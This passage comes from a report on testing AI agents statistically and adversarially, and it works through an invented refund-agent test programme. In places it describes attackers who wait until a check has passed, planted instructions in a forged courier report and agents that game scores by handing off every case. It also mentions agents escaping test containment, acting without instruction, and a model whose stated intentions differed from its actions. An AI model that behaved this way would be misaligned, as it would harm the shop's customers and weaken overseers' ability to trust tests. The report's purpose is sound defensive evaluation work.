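Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, that share fell to 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method can warn a developer that a problem is likely, but it is too imprecise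 to certify a particular failure rate.

It also assumes that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. The experiment closest to testing agents used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Its forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, but a model's answer about what it would do can differ from what it does, as Mythos 5 showed.

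The method needs each prompt's failure probability, which takes many samples to measure when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10 and the original would give it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. With importance sampling, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

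They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. One request had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting such an answer from the model Phi-4, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 19% chance. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with real users.

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates accurately predict the worst risk among unseen requests. However, they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every "unseen" request was a rewording of one they had already measured. Holding out every rewording of some requests would have been a stricter test. The method also requires the model's weights, and they tried it only on single replies from models without extended reasoning.

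Another approach breaks a rare failure into more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses it for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A tester could do something similar with an agent by replaying runs from an intermediate point. Suppose the agent starts exploring outside systems in 1 run in 100, and 1 in 200 replays from those points leads to an attack on such a system. The overall rate is then about 1 in 20,000. Estimating it this way would take a few thousand runs instead of tens of thousands. But the estimate leaves out attacks that begin some other way, and it is reliable only if the replays start from a varied sample of runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that its own statistical guarantees for multi-step tasks also depend on assumptions that audits don't check.

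### When an attacker chooses the input

A failure rate refers to a particular mix of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) requires testers to specify the distribution of prompts before they estimate how often a model does something extreme. So the bound from 3,000 clean runs on ordinary customers' emails doesn't hold for emails from an attacker, who chooses what to send.

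Results against an attacker need to state how many attempts the attacker had. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses ASR@N, the attack success rate with N attempts. The rule of three still works if the tester counts each scenario, with all its attempts, as one trial. Suppose attackers make 150 adaptive attempts at each of 100 scenarios and never succeed. The rule then gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of similar scenarios in which equally skilled attackers would succeed within 150 attempts. Dividing 3 by all 15,000 attempts would give 0.02%, which is wrong because attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. The 3% bound doesn't apply to more skilled attackers or to those who make 1,000 attempts.

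An attacker who knows how the test works can also wait until it ends before attacking. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) studies attackers who can change their behaviour once a statistical check has approved the system. In one test with banking tools, the check approved the system after nine trials, and 11 security violations followed in the next 31 trials with a usable result. More trials before approval would not solve this, because the attacker could wait longer. Random checks after approval would make waiting less useful, because the attacker could never be sure that testing had stopped.

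## Designing a test programme: a worked example for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can read orders, issue refunds of up to $500 and email customers. The shop gets 20,000 requests a month and will accept an average loss of 10 cents per request from refunds it should not have paid. Each test conversation costs 50 cents, and the shop can afford 10,000 of them before release. All figures about the shop, including its test results, are invented.

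### Step 1: list what each permission allows

The shop begins with the damage the agent could do, because a limit on a permission can make thousands of test runs unnecessary.

| Permission | Worst action the shop can reverse | Worst action it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Opening the wrong customer's record | Telling a stranger where a customer lives |
| Issue refunds up to $500 | Refunding the wrong order for an honest customer, who pays it back | Paying a fraudster, who disappears |
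| Email customers | Giving a wrong delivery date | Sending one customer's details to another |

The $500 limit applies to each refund, so an agent that pays 200 fraudulent refunds in an hour could cost the shop $100,000. The shop therefore also limits the daily total and the refunds per customer.

Even an email can cost money. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Canadian airline that was liable after its chatbot promised customers discounts that weren't available.

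### Step 2: write rules that must hold in every run

Much of a refund policy calls for judgement, such as whether a scratch counts as damage. The shop picks out four rules that leave no room for it:

1. The agent refunds an order only after its owner has passed an identity check.
2. Refunds go to the original payment method and never add up to more than the customer paid.
3. The agent gives order details only to the order's owner.
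4. The agent never tells a customer that it has paid a refund unless the payment record shows one.

Good service elsewhere can't make up for breaking one of these rules, so the shop counts violations separately from the success rate. The rules also need to be specific. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that general instructions such as "MUST verify all data" didn't prevent unsafe behaviour, because they didn't address how a particular failure happens.

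The shop then puts as much of each rule as it can into the tools' code. The refund tool rejects refunds to a new card, and the email tool sends only to the address on the account. If a fraudster persuades the agent to try to break either limit, the tool still blocks the action. The agent could still reveal an address in the chat, so the third rule also needs tests with the live model.

### What static tests still do well

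Most of the code around the model is ordinary software. The refund tool, the access rules and the parser that turns the model's text into tool calls should do the same thing every time, so one run is enough to show that the refund tool rejects a request for $500.01.

Kohl and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services apply this kind of testing to the inside of an agent and call it structural testing. They replace the model with a mock, which returns replies the tester wrote in advance. Software records each operation in a trace, and code compares the trace with what should have happened.

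This approach has been tried on an assistant for drivers. In one test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the code checks that the agent looked up the customer and saved exactly that number. The tester can repeat the test in Chinese or German by translating only the customer's message, because the check doesn't depend on the wording of the reply. In another test, a mock plays the start of a conversation and then the live model takes over, so the tester can reach a particular situation without relying on the model to get there by itself.

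The shop also scripts its mock to request a $5,000 refund, a refund to a new card and a refund before any identity check, all of which the tools should reject. These tests take seconds and incur no model costs, so the shop can run them after every code change.

They don't test the model's decisions, though. Kohl and colleagues report 96% coverage for the driver assistant's code, but this figure doesn't show which requests the model would misunderstand. Red Hat, a software company, gives the example of an update that passes every test with a mocked model and then makes the agent search the web whenever a user types "Hello".

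The evidence for structural testing is also limited. Kohl and colleagues say it helped their developers find the causes of failures faster, but they describe their evaluation as qualitative and call for a large comparison of projects with and without it.

### Step 3: write the scenarios

The shop writes five families of scenarios:

- **Ordinary:** a customer has returned a kettle and wants $40 back.
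- **Ambiguous:** a customer with two kettle orders asks for a refund on "the kettle".
- **Impossible within the rules:** a customer has lost access to the phone and email account needed for the identity check.
- **Under pressure:** a customer whose rent is due today wants a refund on her husband's order and says he is in hospital.
- **Hostile:** a fraudster attaches a fake courier report containing instructions for the agent.

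The ordinary scenarios are a random sample of past requests, so that their results apply to future requests. In the impossible scenarios, the agent should pay nothing and pass the case to a person. These scenarios matter because the agents in the Anthropic incidents did the most harm when they were stuck.

It is difficult to know when to stop writing scenarios. Huo and colleagues report that developers decide this project by project, for example by judging whether they have covered enough unusual cases. Chen and colleagues offer a more systematic method, a coverage audit, which looks for unsafe behaviour that an existing test set would miss.

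The SafeAudit tool uses a language model to list sequences of tool calls that an ordinary request might trigger and to work out how each could go wrong. An agent might find two matching records and silently choose one, act on an outdated value, or fail to check that an action worked. SafeAudit then writes realistic requests that could lead to these mistakes even when the user isn't malicious.

To find out which of these cases a benchmark already covers, the researchers turn the benchmark's cases into short safety rules. They add the rules to the agent's instructions one by one and rerun the new cases. If the agent still behaves unsafely in a case after the last rule is added, that case counts as uncovered, because preventing the behaviour would take a rule the benchmark didn't supply.

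Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks in 12 environments. In tests with three older, inexpensive models, the benchmarks missed between 6% and 78% of the new cases, depending on the model and environment. In tests with stronger models in five environments, the benchmarks missed 7% to 13% of the new cases with GPT-5 and 28% to 46% with Qwen3-32B. The researchers conclude that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe patterns.

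That figure depends partly on the agent being tested. For the same benchmarks, the average uncovered rate was 45% with GPT-4o-mini, 30% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% with Llama 3.1 8B. If an agent ignores a good rule that the benchmark supplied, the case still looks uncovered. The model that judged the runs was only 91.5% accurate in earlier tests, so its mistakes could account for a good part of GPT-5's 7% to 13%. The results are convincing evidence that benchmarks have gaps, but they don't reliably show how large those gaps are.

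The shop can use the method without relying on the percentage. Its staff turn their existing scenarios into rules, generate new cases and read the ones that still fail. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, which would suit a refund agent well, an agent replied to the right email thread but took a payment link from a different, forwarded thread. In the shop's version, the agent identifies the right customer but takes the order number from a forwarded email.

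In the two environments where Chen and colleagues varied the number of test cases, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. So the shop can add scenarios in batches and stop when new batches reveal no new kinds of failure. The lack of new failures may only mean that the model writing the scenarios has started repeating itself, so it is worth getting one more batch from a different model or an experienced refund clerk.

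### Step 4: choose the variants and the number of runs

The number of ordinary runs determines how large a refund the agent can issue without supervision. The accepted loss per request, L, divided by the full amount of a wrong refund gives the highest tolerable error rate, and n clean runs support a rate below about 3/n. Setting the two equal gives

highest unsupervised refund ≈ L × n / 3

If the shop accepts an average loss of 10 cents per request, 3,000 runs without a wrong refund support a refund limit of $100. A $500 limit would take 15,000 runs, which the shop can't afford, so it plans for $100 and has a person approve anything larger. The formula is cautious because most wrong refunds would be smaller than the limit. It applies only to customers like those in the sample, so the hostile scenarios need a separate result.

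| Scenarios | Number | Runs of each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, sampled from past requests | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary, repeated | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Impossible within the rules | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Under pressure | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Hostile | 100 | 30 attempts | 3,000 |

Testers run each ambiguous, impossible or pressured scenario five times, once as written, twice reworded and twice with a tool fault. One fault makes the payment service time out after it has paid, to catch an agent that would simply try again and pay twice. In the hostile scenarios, the attacker can lie in the chat, plant instructions in emails and attachments, and revise each attempt after seeing the agent's response.

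### Containing the test

These tests include fraudsters and broken payment services, so they must not touch real money or real customers. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable arrangement. Each run gets a fresh sandbox with its own email server, payment system and other services. A language model writes a script that creates the starting data, and the software replays that script for every run of the scenario. All the runs therefore start from the same state, and what one agent leaves behind cannot affect the next, as it did in the AISI exercise.

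The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published its guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. The guidance covers tests of hacking ability and of agents for cyber defence, so a refund agent is outside its stated scope, but the main recommendations carry over well. ASD's ACSC recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends limiting the agent's permissions, using short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke, and practising shutting the test down. It cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

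The shop uses test credentials that the real payment service would reject and blocks all outside traffic from the sandbox. Before the first run, an engineer tries to send an email from inside the sandbox to an outside address. Another engineer interrupts a run halfway through and measures how long it takes to stop. The Anthropic incidents showed that telling an agent it has no internet access is not a safeguard.

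The shop also needs a plan in case containment fails. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for developers of highly capable agents. One is to check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. AISI did this after its July incident and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. The agencies count an agent's uninstructed actions as a control incident even if it broke only an implicit limit. By that standard, the shop should investigate a test agent that tries to email a journalist, even if no written rule forbids it.

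### Step 5: score the runs

Feng and colleagues rank evidence by how hard it is to manipulate. The final state of the environment comes first, then the tool calls, and then the agent's reply. Their code uses weaker evidence only when stronger evidence isn't enough to answer the question.

This order works well for detecting harm, but it would miss some broken rules. If the agent refunds the right customer without checking who they are, the final database is correct and the mistake shows only in the tool calls. The shop therefore checks both in every run, and a run fails if either check fails.

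Feng and colleagues' system also skips the check when the attacking model reports that its attack failed. This avoids false alarms but misses any harm the attacker didn't detect. Even without counting that harm, the success rates were 90.6% for attackers who could only chat with the agent and 93.9% for those who could also alter what its tools returned. The shop runs its checks whatever the attacker reports.

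Without an attacker, the same agents completed 70.5% of their tasks. The 90.6% counts successful attacks, not completed tasks, so Feng and colleagues are wrong to treat the 20-point gap between the two figures as the benefit of attacks that adapt to the agent. The shop still needs both kinds of result, because an agent that refused every refund would never pay a fraudster but would also turn away honest customers.

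An agent can also find ways to score well without doing the job. NIST advises evaluators to read transcripts for signs of cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly. In the shop's test, handing a case to a person is correct in the impossible scenarios, so an agent that handed over every case would get a perfect score on them. The shop therefore counts an unnecessary handover as a failure in the ordinary scenarios.

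### Checking an AI judge

Code can't easily tell whether an email promises something the policy doesn't offer, so the shop uses a language model as a judge. The choice of judge can change the results a lot. When Chen and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-4.1, the uncovered rate fell from 56% to 46% in one environment and rose from 38% to 44% in another, though their method still beat the simpler one they compared it with. Agreement between two AI judges wouldn't show that they were right, because both could make the same mistakes.

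The shop instead compares its judge with people. Two employees independently label 100 emails that contain a false promise and 100 that don't, and discuss any disagreements. False promises are rare, so the employees have to collect them from old complaints and write some themselves. Suppose the judge catches 90 of the 100 bad emails and wrongly flags 5 of the good ones. If it then flags 8% of the emails in the test, the estimated true rate is

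(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 3.5%

More than half of the flags are therefore probably false alarms. The estimate is also very uncertain, because five false alarms in 100 emails are compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. The true rate of false promises could be anywhere from zero to about 7%. Labelling several hundred more good emails would narrow this range much more than labelling bad ones. The shop can then use the judge's score to compare versions of the agent, while a person reads every flagged email before anyone decides that a rule was broken.

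### Step 6: decide whether to release

The shop sets its thresholds before the test starts, so nobody can adjust them to suit the results. It requires the correct outcome in at least 95% of ordinary runs and 85% of ambiguous, impossible and pressured ones. It allows no violation of the four rules and no fraudulent refund in any family. The table shows the invented results.

| Scenarios | Runs | Correct outcome | Runs with a severe violation |
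|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one run each | 3,000 | 96.5% | 0 |
| Ordinary, repeated | 1,000 | 96.1% | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 1,000 | 88% | 2 |
| Impossible within the rules | 1,000 | 91% | 0 |
| Under pressure | 1,000 | 93% | 4 |
| Hostile | 3,000 | Not scored | 3 |

The nine severe violations block release under the shop's rules, even though the agent meets every threshold for correct outcomes and 99.91% of all runs are free of severe violations. Someone who saw only these averages would recommend release. The team reads all nine transcripts.

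In the two ambiguous runs, the payment service timed out after paying the refund, and the agent paid it again. The refund tool should have blocked the second payment, but it compared each refund only with the price of the order and ignored earlier refunds. In the four pressured runs, the customer passed her own identity check and then got a refund on her husband's order. The tool confirmed that someone had passed a check, but not that this person owned the order.

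Both repairs belong in the refund tool. Kohl and colleagues recommend writing a test that reproduces a failure before fixing it. The shop does this with a mock that makes the same two requests, so future developers can catch the same mistakes without paying for a model. Huo and colleagues note that developers often inspect an agent's steps when debugging but rarely turn what they find into an automated test.

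The failures in the three hostile runs are harder to fix. The agent accepted forged courier reports and refunded goods that the fraudsters had kept. Judging such evidence is part of the agent's job, so a stricter tool wouldn't help. The shop decides that a person must approve any refund that depends on an attachment.

The repeated runs reveal a different weakness, with 31 of the 39 failures coming from five scenarios that all involve gift cards. The shop sends gift-card orders to its staff, which removes most of these failures without changing the model.

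The team then tests the repaired system on newly written ambiguous, pressured and hostile scenarios, because rerunning the old ones would show only that the repairs work for those cases. Suppose none of the 5,000 new runs contains a severe violation. By the rule of three, the agent would then commit a severe violation in fewer than about 1.5% of similar ambiguous scenarios, and in fewer than about 1.5% of similar pressured ones. Equally skilled fraudsters would succeed within 30 attempts in fewer than about 3% of similar hostile scenarios. The release report should state how many rounds of repairs the team needed, because a clean result is weaker evidence if it took five rounds to get.

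The shop releases the agent with a $100 refund limit and a cap on the daily total. A human must approve larger refunds and any based on attachments. The 3,000 clean ordinary runs were done before the repairs, but it is reasonable to keep using them because the repairs only make the refund tool refuse more requests. The shop should still rerun a few hundred to check that the agent copes when the tool refuses.

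### Step 7: decide what triggers a retest

Kohl and colleagues recommend testing an agent after any change to its parts, including its model, prompt, tools and stored documents. Some changes need fewer than the full 10,000 runs.

| Change | What the shop reruns |
|---|---|
| Code in a tool or the parser | All static tests, and live scenarios that use the changed part |
| Prompt or refund policy | All static tests, and 2,000 live runs across all the families |
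| New model | The whole programme |
| New tool or permission | The whole programme, starting with the list of permissions |

A provider can also change a model without announcing it, so the shop needs a small regular test even when its own system stays the same. Red Hat recommends running tests with a mocked model on every code change and tests with the live model every night. In its example, the tester sends the same request eight times and requires the right tool call in 85% of runs, so seven successes are enough. (Red Hat calls this pass@k, a name that usually means the chance of at least one success in k runs.)

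Eight runs are too few to certify an agent. An agent that chooses the right tool only 75% of the time would pass this test 37% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time would fail it 19% of the time. But if an agent that usually gets eight out of eight suddenly gets three, something has probably changed. The shop should use the nightly test to detect sudden drops and run a larger test when it finds one.

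### Is all this testing worth the cost?

The main objection to such a programme is its price. The 10,000 runs cost $5,000 and the second round another $2,500. Sending ten requests eight times each night adds about $1,200 a month. Staff time may cost more than any of these, because people have to write scenarios, label emails and read transcripts. A shop that repeated the whole programme after every weekly change to its prompt would spend over $20,000 a month to keep losses below $2,000.

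The shop could change the agent less often by collecting prompt changes and testing them together once a month. It could also run the cheapest tests first. Kohl and colleagues follow the common engineering practice of running expensive tests of the whole system only after cheap tests of its individual parts pass. An agent with a broken refund tool then fails within seconds, before the shop pays for any test conversations.

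A smaller shop with $500 could afford 1,000 runs. It might use 400 for different ordinary requests, 300 for ambiguous, impossible and pressured ones, and 300 for ten hostile scenarios with 30 attempts each. By the formula in Step 4, 400 clean runs support an unsupervised limit of only about $13. That limit might still be useful if many of the shop's refunds are small, since staff can approve the rest. The shop would learn little about fraudsters from ten scenarios, so it should rely on limits in the refund tool and not let the agent act on attachments.

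More testing can also pay for itself. Suppose 5% of the larger shop's requests are for more than $100, and an employee has to approve each of these at a cost of $2. The shop then spends $2,000 a month on approvals. Raising the limit to $500 would take 12,000 more clean runs, which would cost $6,000 and save that much in three months. If the provider is likely to replace the model before then, it is cheaper to keep having an employee approve these requests.

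### What official guidance and the law require

Official bodies increasingly recommend tests like these, but most of their guidance is voluntary. The US standards agency NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of good practice for automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agent systems. Researchers sent NIST their findings on agent reliability in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). A companion publication to the draft, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), shows how to estimate the uncertainty in a benchmark score and separate the sources of its variation. Neither the draft nor its companion requires companies to run tests.

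NAAIMES (2026), an international evaluation network, leaves adversarial tests and tests of agents out of its best-practice document. The network notes that agents raise extra questions about reliability and sandboxes, and refers readers to sources including AI 800-2 and the Princeton reliability study.

Cyber security agencies are more explicit about attacks. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, they want companies to begin with low-risk tasks and to test and attack their own agents throughout the system's life. In July, ASD (2026) also recommended regular adversarial testing and said that agents should get more autonomy only as confidence in them grows. The shop's $100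 limit follows this approach. In October, US agencies published voluntary guidance on test sandboxes. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. They must also resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, for example with inputs designed to make the model fail.

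The article doesn't expressly require repeated or adversarial tests, or specify a number of runs or attack attempts. But it would be hard to show consistent performance with one run of each test, or resistance to attack without trying any attacks. Article 9 comes closer, requiring providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, much as the shop does in Step 6. Article 55 does require adversarial testing, but only of developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, not of a shop that rents one.

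An ordinary refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but an agent that decides whether people qualify for a loan probably is. The European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, so a company building the loan agent should check which date applies.
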